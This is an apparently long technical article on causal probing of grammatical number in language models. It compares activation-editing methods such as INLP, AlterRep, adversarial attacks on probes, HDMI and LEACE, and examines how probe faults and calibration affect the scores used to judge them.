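For each behaviour, Raj chooses the strength with the largest intended effect among those that keep the loss on three standard benchmarks within a limit, rather than combining the two goals into one score. The effects on behaviour carried over well to new examples, with a rank correlation of 0.945. But when the limit was one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings passed both the behaviour test and the benchmark test on new data. With a limit of three points, 72.7% passed. The first figure is low partly because the test requires the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit. If steering changed whether the model was right on 5% of 1,500 questions, sampling error alone would put that lower end about one point below the estimate.

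The same approach would work with oracle probes. A researcher could require a selectivity of at least 0.9, say, and choose the edit strength with the highest completeness among those that meet the requirement. This makes sense when collateral damage would ruin the conclusion, because reliability lets extra completeness make up for lost selectivity.

### How faults in the probes affect the scores

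An oracle probe that mixes the two nouns' numbers distorts both scores. Suppose the off-target probe, which is meant to read the number of "keys", also responds half as strongly to the subject's number. This is the mixed score from the section on held-out accuracy, with the two nouns swapped. For "the boy with the keys", this probe gives "keys" a 73% probability of being plural. A flawless edit, which changes only the subject to plural, raises that probability to 95%, so selectivity is only 0.70.

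Suppose the target probe is the one that mixes the two. In "the boy with the key", both nouns are singular. The mixed probe gives a completeness of 0.73 to an edit that makes only the subject plural, and 0.95 to an edit that makes both nouns plural. A clean probe of the same steepness would give both edits 0.88.

A good off-target probe would catch the careless edit if someone had listed the other noun's number as an off-target concept. If nobody had, and both edits were perfectly selective on the listed concepts, the clean edit would have a reliability of 0.84 and the careless one 0.98. A researcher who picks the method or strength with the highest reliability would choose the edit that best matches the oracle probe's mistake. This is quite likely when the editing probe was trained on equally correlated data.

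If an off-target probe always gives the same output, every edit gets the highest possible selectivity, 1. Something like this probably happened in part of the comparison by Khorasani and colleagues. Besides the Wikipedia sentences, they used CausalGym, a collection of short sentences grouped by grammatical pattern. Their off-target concept was the most recent preposition among the last 12 tokens, with the values "none", "of", "in", "with/by" and "other". In four of the groups, all four editing methods had a selectivity of exactly 1.0000 on both language models.

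One of Khorasani and colleagues' example prompts, "John walked because", contains no preposition. If no prompt in a group contains one, the correct label is always "none", and a probe can reach 100% held-out accuracy by always predicting "none". They don't discuss this possibility, but it would explain 32 perfect scores from methods that differ widely elsewhere.

Perfect selectivity also raises reliability. In the group that tests gender, AlterRep had a completeness of 0.50 on Pythia-70M but a reliability of 0.67. Khorasani and colleagues test each pair of sentences in both directions, from "he" to "she" and from "she" to "he". An edit that pushed every activation towards the same gender would therefore have a completeness of exactly 0.50.

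A probe that responds only weakly to its concept can cause the same problem as a constant one, because it will miss moderate damage to that concept. Researchers can check for this by making a deliberately unselective edit, such as one that also changes the grammatical number of "keys", and seeing whether the off-target probe's output changes. If it doesn't, a high selectivity score from that probe is no evidence that an edit is selective.

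### Calibration

The scores use probabilities, so they also depend on how confident a probe is. A probe for a two-valued concept computes a number called the logit, then converts it to a probability with the logistic function. Logits of 0, 1 and 2 become probabilities of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88. Doubling every logit keeps each one on the same side of zero, so the probe's predictions and accuracy don't change. But it would raise the completeness of a counterfactual edit that leaves the target probe at a logit of 1 from 0.73 to 0.88.

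Held-out accuracy can't show whether a probe is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. As *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct about 80% of the time.

Overconfidence can also lower a score. If a removal leaves the target probe at a logit of 0.5, its completeness is 0.76, but doubling the probe's logits lowers that to 0.54. An overconfident probe thus makes a successful counterfactual edit look more complete and an imperfect removal look less complete, which biases any comparison between the two families of methods. Canby and colleagues make this comparison with probes they chose by accuracy, and they describe no step for calibrating them.

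An overconfident off-target probe affects selectivity differently depending on whether the edit changes the probe's answer. If an edit lowers the logit from 2 to 1, selectivity is 0.83, and doubling the logits raises it to 0.90. If the edit moves the logit from 1 to −1, selectivity is 0.37, and doubling the logits lowers it to 0.14. Overconfidence therefore understates small disturbances and exaggerates those that change the probe's answer, so it could change which of two methods looks more selective.

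Probes can be badly calibrated even when they work well as classifiers. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, 2026) trained linear probes on four language models to judge whether an answer to a medical question was correct. The probes had a mean expected calibration error of 0.341, while values under 0.05 usually count as good. This error is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of positive cases, with predictions grouped by probability. The training set had only 800 examples, and a probe with thousands of inputs can easily become overconfident when trained on so few.

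MLP probes may be less well calibrated than linear ones. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained both kinds to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using 600 examples per subject area. The MLPs had substantially higher calibration error in every area, which the paper attributes mainly to overfitting. Canby and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of sentences, so their MLPs are less likely to have this problem, but confirming that would require measuring their calibration error.

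Poor calibration can be avoided. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that its probes were calibrated without any correction, because the researchers kept the version of each probe that did best on validation data. The paper also notes that a probe close to chance can easily get a low calibration error. If half of the subjects are plural and the probe always outputs 0.50, it is perfectly calibrated but can't tell singular subjects from plural ones. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is safer because it also penalises a probe for being uninformative.

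### Correcting the probabilities

The simplest correction is temperature scaling. The researcher divides every logit by the same number *T* before converting it into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*logit*/*T*))

The researcher chooses the *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out examples. If training had doubled all the logits, *T* would be about 2, which would undo the doubling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling can't reduce accuracy, because it leaves the order of the predictions unchanged. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the logit. This can correct a probe that favours one value, but it may change some of the probe's predictions.

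Mishra and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on half of their held-out examples and measured the result on the other half. It reduced the mean calibration error from 0.341 to 0.135, while isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, reduced it only to 0.234. Each half had about 100 examples, which is few for fitting a flexible method or measuring calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated probe could show an error of roughly 0.1 if its predictions were spread over ten groups of ten, so the true error of the corrected probes may be lower than 0.135. An experiment on the scale of the agreement data would have enough examples, because the 5% of sentences set aside for choosing among probes comes to about 30,000.

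The balance of singular and plural subjects in the calibration examples affects how to interpret the probe's probabilities. If 70% of these subjects are singular, a calibrated probe should output 0.70 for singular when an activation contains no information about number. The removal formula would then give a completeness of 0.60 to an edit that had removed all of that information. Calibrating on equally many singular and plural subjects avoids this.

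Calibration can't make a probe measure the right concept. A probe that mixes the subject's number with the other noun's can be perfectly calibrated on the data it was trained on, and its output will still change when only "keys" changes. Researchers also calibrate probes on unedited activations, so the probabilities may not be calibrated on edited ones.

### What to report beside the scores

Several probes for each concept are better than one. Canby and colleagues give standard errors below 0.002 for their final-layer scores, but errors that small presumably reflect only the choice of test sentences. They don't show how much the scores would change with another probe. Klein's occupation probes were tied on accuracy but differed more than fourfold in how far a change of gender moved them, so the difference between oracle probes could easily be larger than 0.002. Researchers can estimate this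 difference by training each probe with several random seeds and on different samples, then reporting the range of scores across both linear and MLP probes.

Each off-target concept needs its own score in addition to the average. Raj's method scores an edit by its worst benchmark result, and an analogous rule for oracle probes would use the lowest selectivity instead of the mean. Separate scores for each value of the concept, such as singular and plural, would reveal an edit that replaces every activation with the same stock one.

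The same table should include the trivial edits and a random edit of the same size as the real one. To make the random edit, the researcher measures how far the real edit moved an activation, then adds a random vector of that length to the original activation. If the random edit changes the off-target probes' outputs as much as the real edit did, the loss of selectivity may come from the size of the change and have little to do with the concept. If the random edit scores almost as well on completeness as the real one, the real edit's direction contributes very little to that score.

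A random edit is a weak baseline, though. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with any particular direction, so it moves a linear probe's logit only about 4% as far as an edit of the same length along the probe's weights. In Raj's experiments, the learned directions changed the probability of the intended answer by 0.124, while random ones of equal length changed it by 0.001. Raj also used stricter controls, including directions computed from examples with shuffled labels and directions that disturbed the model's output on unrelated text as much as the real edit did. The learned directions clearly outperformed these too.

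Random edits can also change a model's output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the stories written by the model OLMo. At the highest strength it reports in detail, a random direction lowered the study's measure of social events by 7.8 percentage points compared with no edit. Compared with the random edit, steering towards social events still raised the measure by 33.9 points, and steering away lowered it by 24.9. Without the random control, a reader might have attributed to the intended direction an effect that a random edit partly shares. The paper used a single random direction, which it describes as a limited control, whereas Raj drew 20 for each comparison.

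Directions for other real concepts make a harder test than random ones. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a steering vector for a task with several equally large alternatives. A Llama model responded only to the task vector, but a Qwen model also responded to several of the structured alternatives. Qwen responded less to a random direction, so a random control alone would have made its steering look more specific than it was. For an edit to the subject's number, a comparable control would be an equally large edit along the tense direction, scored with the same oracle probes.

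## What published comparisons of edits have found

Canby and colleagues compared six ways of editing the activation at the gap, two meant to remove the subject's grammatical number and four meant to reverse it. Their main conclusion changed after they tested models besides BERT, and a later comparison by other researchers doesn't fully agree with the revised conclusion.

### How the six edits work

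INLP finds its directions one at a time, training a new linear probe for each, whereas RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) optimises all its directions together. One optimiser trains a linear classifier to predict the subject's number after the subtraction, while another adjusts the subtracted directions to make that classifier fail. The aim is to remove as few directions as possible.

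AlterRep reuses INLP's directions to push the activation towards the intended value. With one direction and a strength of 1, it reflects a singular activation across the probe's boundary to the plural side, and higher strengths push it further.

The other three are adversarial attacks on an MLP editing probe. FGSM (fast gradient sign method) takes a single step, moving every number by the same amount *ε* in the direction that lowers the probe's error for "plural". The gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes with each number, gives that direction:

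*h′* = *h* − *ε* · sign(gradient of the error)

In BERT this changes nearly all 768 numbers, however little each one matters to the probe, so the activation moves about *ε*√768, or 28*ε*. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes 40 smaller steps and recalculates the gradient at each one, so it can follow a curved boundary more accurately than a single step can. It also pulls back any number that has moved more than *ε* from its original value. AutoAttack combines several attacks: a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically, a search for the smallest change that alters the probe's prediction, and a random search that needs no gradients.

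Canby and colleagues classify INLP, RLACE and AlterRep as linear edits and the three attacks as nonlinear, but the two groups also differ in how they change the activation. The linear edits use linear probes and subtract or add whole directions, while the attacks use MLPs and change each number in the activation by no more than a set limit. Running PGD against a linear probe would help show which of these differences matters.

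### The final layer of BERT

These are the scores for four of the edits on BERT's final layer, each at its most reliable strength:

| Edit | Goal | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

PGD and AutoAttack both had a reliability of 0.51. The first version of the paper lists AlterRep's selectivity as 0.7842, but that would make its reliability 0.88, which differs from the printed value. A selectivity of 0.7162 would match the printed reliability.

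AlterRep clearly performed best. FGSM changed the target probe's reading almost as thoroughly but disturbed the reading of the other noun far more. INLP and RLACE disturbed that reading least but also changed the target probe's reading little. This may be partly because the oracle probes were never trained on edited activations, as the next section discusses.

None of these scores is impressive compared with those of the trivial edits in the previous section. Wiping the whole activation would score about 0.68 as a removal, well above INLP and RLACE, and about 0.51 as a counterfactual edit, roughly matching the three attacks. Replacing every activation with a stock one would score about 0.90, beating AlterRep. These estimates assume confident probes, but the probe for the other noun was weak, so the true baselines for BERT could be somewhat different. The estimates are close enough to the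 published scores that someone should measure the true baselines.

The attacks were more reliable than AlterRep in every BERT layer up to the ninth, and AlterRep led only in layers 10 to 12. The two removal methods were less reliable than all four counterfactual edits at every layer.

### The effect on BERT's choice of verb

Before any edit, BERT gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in 98.62% of the test sentences. Canby and colleagues passed the edited final-layer activations to BERT's prediction head, which turns activations into word probabilities, and measured how far this accuracy fell. AlterRep and the attacks could reduce it almost to zero. INLP and RLACE reduced it less.

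Canby and colleagues take this as a strong sign that more complete edits produce stronger results, and that completeness is therefore worth measuring. They don't claim to have shown that BERT uses the subject's number, and they note that edits to earlier layers might have given different results.

Comparing removal edits with counterfactual edits is less informative than it looks, because the two have different goals. A perfect counterfactual edit should make BERT prefer the wrong verb in nearly every sentence, which would lower its accuracy by about 97 points. A perfect removal should leave BERT with no basis for choosing. Its accuracy would then fall 49 points to 50% if it guessed evenly, or 29 points to about 70% if it always chose the singular. Counterfactual edits would therefore have the larger effect even if both kinds of edit worked perfectly.

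An edit's effect on task accuracy depends much more on its completeness than on its selectivity. AlterRep and FGSM can both reduce BERT's accuracy almost to zero, although FGSM is far less selective. On Pythia-160M, a small left-to-right language model, strengthening the attacks beyond their most reliable setting lowered task accuracy further but made them less selective. So a researcher who chose the edit with the largest effect on the output could easily choose one that does too much damage. The link with completeness has exceptions, since INLP and RLACE had similar effects on accuracy at settings where their completeness differed.

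### How four more models changed the conclusion

The February 2025 version of the paper covers only BERT. According to its abstract, nonlinear edits are more reliable in early and intermediate layers, and linear edits in later ones. The claim about linear edits is too broad, because only AlterRep did well in the final layer. The other two linear methods, INLP and RLACE, scored below all three attacks there.

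In the abstract published in December 2025, Canby and colleagues conclude instead that nonlinear edits are "almost always more reliable than linear interventions". They hadn't revised the BERT results. They had added GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, all of which predict the next word from the preceding text alone. The final-layer reliability scores for all five models are:

| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
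|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| RLACE | 0.429 | 0.495 | 0.627 | – | – |
| AlterRep | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| FGSM | 0.552 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| PGD | 0.509 | 0.980 | 0.943 | – | – |
| AutoAttack | 0.514 | 0.970 | 0.938 | – | – |

They ran only three of the edits on the two largest models to save computing time.

The attacks score at least 0.92 for reliability on all four new models, which is high. An edit with reliability *R* must have a completeness and a selectivity of at least *R* / (2 − *R*), because neither can exceed 1, so the attacks have at least 0.85 on both. INLP scores 0.106 on GPT-2, barely above the 0.08 that an edit would get for doing nothing.

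BERT's layers 10 to 12 are the only exceptions to the new conclusion across all the layers of the five models. But the evidence is narrower than "almost always" suggests, because every score comes from the same task and pair of concepts, and three of the five models are Pythia models. The three attacks also have very similar scores on each model, so they are closer to one successful method than to three. The results do show that attacking an MLP probe works very well for grammatical number in these left-to-right models.

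Canby and colleagues say that the attacks are highly reliable across all models and layers, but in their own table all three attacks score 0.56 or lower on BERT's final layer.

It's unclear why BERT is different, but one possible reason is that the probe for the other noun is weaker on BERT. In the later version, Canby and colleagues report oracle-probe accuracies of 97.3% for the subject and 94.4% for the other noun. They don't name the model, but it is probably Pythia-160M, their main example. If singular nouns are as common in that test set as in the BERT one, the probe for the other noun removes about 70% of the errors that a constant answer would make, compared with 37% on BERT. Because uncertain probe predictions lower selectivity, the probe may account for some of the attacks' poor selectivity on BERT. It wouldn't explain why AlterRep did so much better than the attacks, since the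 same probe was used to score them all.

### Removal and linearity reconsidered

In February 2025, Canby and colleagues reported that every counterfactual edit was more reliable than every removal method. They used this to answer Kumar and colleagues, arguing that the most serious problems with causal probing mostly affect concept removal. This finding also did not hold for the new models. INLP, a removal method, scored higher than AlterRep, a counterfactual edit, on all three Pythia models (0.841 to 0.597 on Pythia-1.4B), and RLACE, the other removal method, scored higher than AlterRep on GPT-2. The attacks still scored higher than both removal methods on every model in the table. The published abstract no longer includes the claim that removal is less reliable.

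Scores for removal and counterfactual edits are only roughly comparable, because a baseline that erases everything from the activations scores higher as a removal than as a counterfactual edit. On Pythia-6.9B, INLP's 0.751 is only modestly above the baseline for removal, and AlterRep's 0.519 is barely above the baseline for counterfactual edits.

The comparison doesn't include some newer removal methods. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found that mean projection and LEACE remove information in a more targeted way. Mean projection subtracts the component along the difference between the average activations for each value of the concept. LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations that prevents a linear probe from detecting the concept. The low scores of INLP and RLACE therefore don't show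 that removal methods in general would score poorly.

On Pythia-160M, the linear edits were much more reliable in the first and last layers than in between. Canby and colleagues suggest that models may encode grammatical number nonlinearly in the intermediate layers and linearly at the end, where the model must choose a word from the activation. If so, studies that find linear encodings in the first or last layer may be weak evidence about the layers between them.

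They present this as a conjecture and point out that INLP and AlterRep became much less reliable in GPT-2's final layer, where the conjecture predicts the opposite. The comparison between models also fits the conjecture poorly. Linear edits should do especially well on GPT-2 and Pythia, because the final activation goes almost directly into a weighted sum for each word, while BERT's prediction head has another nonlinear step. Yet AlterRep beat the attacks on BERT and lost badly to them on the other models. An edit's reliability also depends on how well its directions and strength suit the model, so a low score for AlterRep isn't good evidence that the encoding is nonlinear.

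### An edit computed from the model's own output

Khorasani and colleagues used the same scores to test an edit they call hidden-state driven margin intervention (HDMI), which needs no editing probe. They were concerned that an editing probe's boundary may differ from the one the language model uses.

In a left-to-right model, the output layer has a vector *w* for every word in the vocabulary. The score for a word is *w·h* plus a constant, and words with higher scores are more probable. To make the subject of "The boy with the keys" plural, HDMI raises the score of "lock" and lowers that of "locks". The direction that does this most efficiently is the difference between the two words' vectors. At the final layer this direction stays the same at every step, so the 30 steps of size 1 that Khorasani and colleagues used add up to

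*h′* = *h* + 30 (*w*_lock − *w*_locks)

So at this layer HDMI is a linear edit, although its direction changes from verb to verb.

Subtracting the vector for "locks" matters because the two words may have similar vectors. Moving the activation towards "lock" alone could then raise the score of "locks" more than the score of "lock". Khorasani and colleagues prove that this can happen. When they tested the edit without the subtraction on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, completeness fell from 0.94 to 0.74, while selectivity stayed at 0.81.

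On the Wikipedia sentences, the scores for completeness, selectivity and reliability were:

| Edit | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 / 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.93 / 0.85 / 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 / 0.65 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.32 / 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 / 0.33 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 1.00 / 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 / 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 0.53 / 0.61 |

An appendix gives PGD's reliability on Pythia-70M as 0.47 instead of 0.61. All three of PGD's Pythia-70M scores in that appendix are identical to its scores for Llama, so the 0.47 is probably a copying error.

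HDMI has the highest reliability on both models. On Llama, AlterRep also has much higher reliability than the two attacks, which conflicts with the published conclusion of Canby and colleagues.

The attacks probably did badly because Khorasani and colleagues tried so few limits. FGSM scored 0.61 on Pythia-70M, but Canby and colleagues got 0.934 with it on Pythia-160M, a larger model from the same family. The 0.934 is higher than HDMI's score on either model. A fair test of HDMI would compare it with attacks tuned over the full range of limits on the same model.

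### HDMI on other kinds of sentence

Khorasani and colleagues also tested 12 groups of sentences from CausalGym, including the four in which the off-target probe probably gave a constant answer. The table shows reliability for seven of the other eight, with Llama first and Pythia-70M second. In a cleft sentence, such as "It was the boy who left", the word order emphasises one part. In a filler-gap sentence, a word such as "what" stands in for a phrase missing later in the sentence.

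| Sentences | HDMI | AlterRep | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement, with a prepositional phrase | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.91 / 0.51 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.36 / 0.92 |
| Reflexive pronouns, with a prepositional phrase | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.94 | 0.41 / 0.76 |
| Subordination, with a relative clause | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.26 | 0.78 / 0.51 |
| Subordination, with a prepositional phrase | 0.95 / 0.85 | 0.93 / 0.70 | 0.97 / 0.23 | 0.69 / 0.41 |
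| Clefts | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Filler-gap, hierarchy | 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 1.00 |
| Filler-gap, subject | 0.63 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.96 / 0.51 | 0.95 / 0.30 |

Khorasani and colleagues say that HDMI is consistently more reliable than earlier methods. This is nearly true on Pythia-70M, where HDMI had or tied for the best score in 11 of the 12 groups. On Llama, though, FGSM did better than HDMI in four groups, and AlterRep did better in the filler-gap group with a prepositional phrase, which is missing from the table.

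The results for PGD are another sign of poor tuning. PGD is a more thorough version of FGSM, and the two differed by less than 0.05 on every model for which Canby and colleagues report both. But here, on Llama's verb agreement with a prepositional phrase, FGSM scores 0.91 and PGD only 0.36. PGD's completeness is also about 0.36, so the target probe still gave the original grammatical number a higher probability after the edit.

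On Pythia-70M, the accuracy of some editing probes fell to about 70%, which made the older methods (AlterRep, FGSM and PGD) unstable. Khorasani and colleagues moved more of the data into training those probes, which helped, but they don't report the new accuracy. HDMI's advantage on this model may therefore be partly due to the older methods' inaccurate probes. This is still a practical point in HDMI's favour, since a researcher with little labelled data would have the same problem.

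### What the HDMI scores depend on

Khorasani and colleagues trained their oracle probes on separate data and subsampled it so that the target and off-target concepts were approximately independent. They report probe accuracy above 90%, apart from the problem with the editing probes on Pythia-70M.

For the Wikipedia sentences, they gave the off-target concept, the other noun's number, a third value, "none", for sentences with no such noun. About 83% of the sentences that Canby and colleagues used have no such noun. If the mix is the same here, a probe that always answered "none" would be 83% accurate, so an accuracy of 90% is less reassuring than it sounds because it would remove only about 41% of that probe's errors. Selectivity would also mostly measure whether the probe still answered "none" after the edit, rather than whether the edit left the number of "keys" unchanged. The scores are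 therefore not directly comparable with those of Canby and colleagues, even on the same sentences.

The target probe raises a different problem. At the final layer, the subject's number almost always agrees with the verb form that the model is about to predict, so a probe could read the upcoming verb instead of the subject. The BERT results allow a partial check. BERT prefers the correct verb in 98.62% of sentences, so a probe that read only this preference would have an accuracy of 98.62%. The oracle probe's accuracy was 99.4%. If both figures cover the same sentences, the conflict-case formula gives

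(0.994 − 0.9862) / (1 − 0.9862) ≈ 0.57

So the probe correctly classified the subject as singular or plural in at least 57% of the sentences where BERT preferred the wrong verb. The probe must be using something besides BERT's verb preference, though it may still weight that preference heavily. The same check isn't possible for Llama or Pythia-70M because an accuracy of "above 90%" is too imprecise.

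This matters more for HDMI than for the other edits, because HDMI is designed to change the upcoming verb. If the target probe mostly reads that verb, HDMI will have high completeness whether or not it changes anything that encodes the subject. Testing the probes on sentences where the model gives the wrong verb a higher probability than the right one would help show whether they read the verb or the subject.

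HDMI is also a poor test of whether a model uses the subject's number. Its edits are chosen to change the verb, so a switch from "locks" to "lock" would show only that the edit worked as designed.

Khorasani and colleagues also tried a version that looks ahead to later words, but they give only examples and no scores. In one, they steered the model from "his" to "her" and it wrote that "the boy with the red shirt took her own bag", then began the next sentence with "She". They take "She" as a sign that the activation now encoded the other gender. But "her" was already in the text by then, and that word could easily lead a language model to continue with "She".

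## When edited activations differ from those the probe was trained on

Researchers measure a probe's held-out accuracy on natural activations, which a model computes from real text. They then apply the probe to edited activations, which the model might never produce from any sentence. The probe outputs a probability for any vector, but training shapes that output mainly near the training examples. An accuracy of 99.4% on natural activations is therefore only indirect evidence of how accurately the probe classifies edited ones.

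Unlike a removal, a counterfactual edit has a natural target. If the edit makes "boy" plural, the result should resemble the activation BERT computes for "The boys with the keys".

### What a probe outputs after a removal

In their 2024 version, Canby and colleagues find that no sentence would match the removal of number from "The girl with the keys [MASK] the door", because an English subject has to be singular or plural. The oracle probe's training data therefore contains no examples of activations with number removed.

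Suppose that after a removal the probe outputs 0.90 for singular on every activation, including those that came from plural subjects. Nobody could use this output to tell which subjects were originally plural, so the removal has worked as far as this probe can detect. But the output is 0.40 away from an even split, so completeness is only

1 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.20

A linear probe can behave like this. Let *s* = *w·h* be the part of the activation that the probe reads, with *s* = −1 for singular subjects and *s* = 3 for plural ones. The probe's decision boundary is halfway between these values, at *s* = 1, and its logit for singular is 2.2 × (1 − *s*). On unedited activations, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99. The table shows three ways of removing grammatical number, assuming that 70% of subjects are singular.

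| Edit | *s* after the edit | Output for singular | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set *s* to zero | 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Set *s* to its average | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Set *s* to the probe's boundary | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three edits give every activation the same *s*, so they remove the same information. Their scores differ only because the edits leave activations at different distances from the probe's boundary. The first edit is the subtraction that INLP repeats, and the second is close to what LEACE does.

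INLP's published completeness of 0.33 on BERT's final layer is ambiguous for the same reason. It means that the probe's top prediction had an average probability of about 0.83 after the edit. The removal may have worked if that prediction was "singular" for every sentence, but it failed if the prediction matched each subject's original value.

Researchers can distinguish these cases by averaging the probe's output separately for originally singular and originally plural subjects. If the average output for "singular" is 0.90 in both groups, the probe no longer detects the original number. If it is 0.90 for the originally singular subjects and 0.10 for the originally plural ones, the probe still detects the number easily. Completeness is 0.20 in both cases, so this comparison should appear beside any completeness score for a removal. Canby and colleagues report only averages over all the sentences.

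### Is the idea of removal at fault?

Canby and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They note that INLP scored far below AlterRep, although both used the same linear probes. They accept that unfamiliar activations may explain the gap, but they attribute the problem to removal itself rather than to the oracle probe. They argue that any removal method should be expected to score low, because a "nullified" activation, unlike a counterfactual one, has no natural equivalent.

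This reply has three problems. First, some English sentences come close to a removal. "The sheep near the gate [MASK] the grass" doesn't indicate whether there is one sheep or several, so BERT's activation at the gap should contain little information about the subject's number. Researchers could collect such sentences and see what the oracle probe outputs for them. BERT may represent an unknown number differently from a missing one, but these sentences would at least provide unedited activations to compare with the edited ones.

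Removal also has a clear meaning that doesn't depend on any sentence. It means that after the edit, no one can predict the original number from the activation better than by guessing. But it is hard to decide what a probe trained on natural activations should output after such an edit.

A fault in the idea itself should appear in every model. Canby and colleagues later tested three Pythia models, and INLP scored higher than AlterRep on all three.

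Their reply does raise a real problem for experiments on the model's behaviour, because BERT's later layers, like the probe, have never processed activations without grammatical number. If BERT chooses the wrong verb form after a removal, the cause may be the missing number information or some other disruption from the unfamiliar activation.

### Frozen and retrained probes

Canby and colleagues train their oracle probes on natural activations, then freeze them and apply them to edited ones. Researchers can instead train a new probe on the edited activations, using the original labels. A frozen probe helps them estimate what information the model's later layers, which are also frozen, could still extract. Retraining helps them find out whether the information survives in any form that this type of probe can learn.

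A perfect removal should be judged against a different score for each kind of probe. If the edited activations contain no information about number, a retrained probe does best by ignoring them and giving each label a probability equal to its share of the examples, about 70% for singular and 30% for plural. Its accuracy will then be 69.8% and its cross-entropy 0.88 bits. If a retrained probe does clearly better than this on new examples, some of the information has survived.

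Canby and colleagues keep the even split as the target for frozen probes, because a probe that has never seen edited activations has had no chance to learn to output the label shares for them. But it hasn't learned to output 50% for edited activations either, so it may miss the target even when nothing is wrong with the edit.

Researchers learn more from using both kinds of probe, provided they have the same design:

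| Frozen probe's output | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Differs with the original number | Beats the label shares | The information survives in its usual form |
| Same for both numbers | Beats the label shares | The information survives in a changed form |
| Same for both numbers | Doesn't beat them | This type of probe finds no information |
| Differs with the original number | Doesn't beat them | The retraining went wrong |

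The last combination suggests a training failure, because the new probe could have copied the frozen one and adjusted its confidence. In the second case, it's unclear whether the model's later layers can use what remains. They weren't trained on it, but they are much larger than a probe and may respond to patterns that the frozen probe misses.

Success on a retrained probe matters less for a counterfactual edit. For example, flipping an activation across a linear probe's boundary can work as intended even though a retrained probe could still recover the original number.

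### What LEACE guarantees

For linear probes, researchers can prove that an edit has removed a concept without training a probe to check. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can beat a constant prediction of the concept if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept.

One direction of the proof assumes that the classes have the same average activation. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum, so its average score over all plural activations equals its score for the average plural activation. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the score, so its average over many scores is at least as high as its value at the average score. The probe's cross-entropy on the real activations is therefore at least as high as it would be if each one were replaced by the average for its class. Since those averages are identical, the probe would give them all the same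 score, and a constant prediction does at least as well.

LEACE makes the averages equal in four steps:

1. Subtract the overall average from each activation.
2. Rescale the result so that it varies equally in all directions, with no correlation between them.
3. Find the component that is correlated with the concept.
4. Convert that component back to the original scale and subtract it from the original activation.

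LEACE achieves the guarantee with the smallest average squared change of any edit that multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that erasing a concept with a steering vector is the special case of LEACE in which activations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Real activations rarely meet those conditions, so the two edits usually differ.

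The guarantee covers cross-entropy and other convex measures of error, but not accuracy. Suppose that after an edit every singular activation has *s* = 0, while three quarters of the plural ones have *s* = 1 and the rest have *s* = −3. Both groups average zero, so a linear probe trained on cross-entropy gives *s* zero weight. But the rule "plural if *s* is above 0.5" correctly classifies every singular activation and three quarters of the plural ones. If the two are equally common, its accuracy is 87.5%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives a similar warning about AUROC, which measures ranking. The AUROC of *s* here is 0.75, although one might expect 0.5 for an erased concept.

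An MLP could do even better, identifying every subject's number correctly by checking whether *s* is zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore includes nonlinear probes in its tests of erasure. *LEACE* conjectures that, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose, any practical edit that stops every nonlinear probe from recovering a concept will also damage the activation. In the worst case, the activation could hold the concept in encrypted form, which a retrained MLP could not practically decode.

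### What the guarantee doesn't cover

In tests on BERT's final layer with short biographies, a small LEACE edit reduced newly trained linear probes for gender to chance accuracy. RLACE came close, but INLP did not. For parts of speech, LEACE removed only 17 of the 768 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common tag.

The choice of method also affected the conclusion about BERT. Removing part-of-speech information hurt word prediction most at layer 6 with INLP, but at layer 11 with LEACE. INLP had removed almost half of the dimensions, so much of its effect may have been unrelated to parts of speech.

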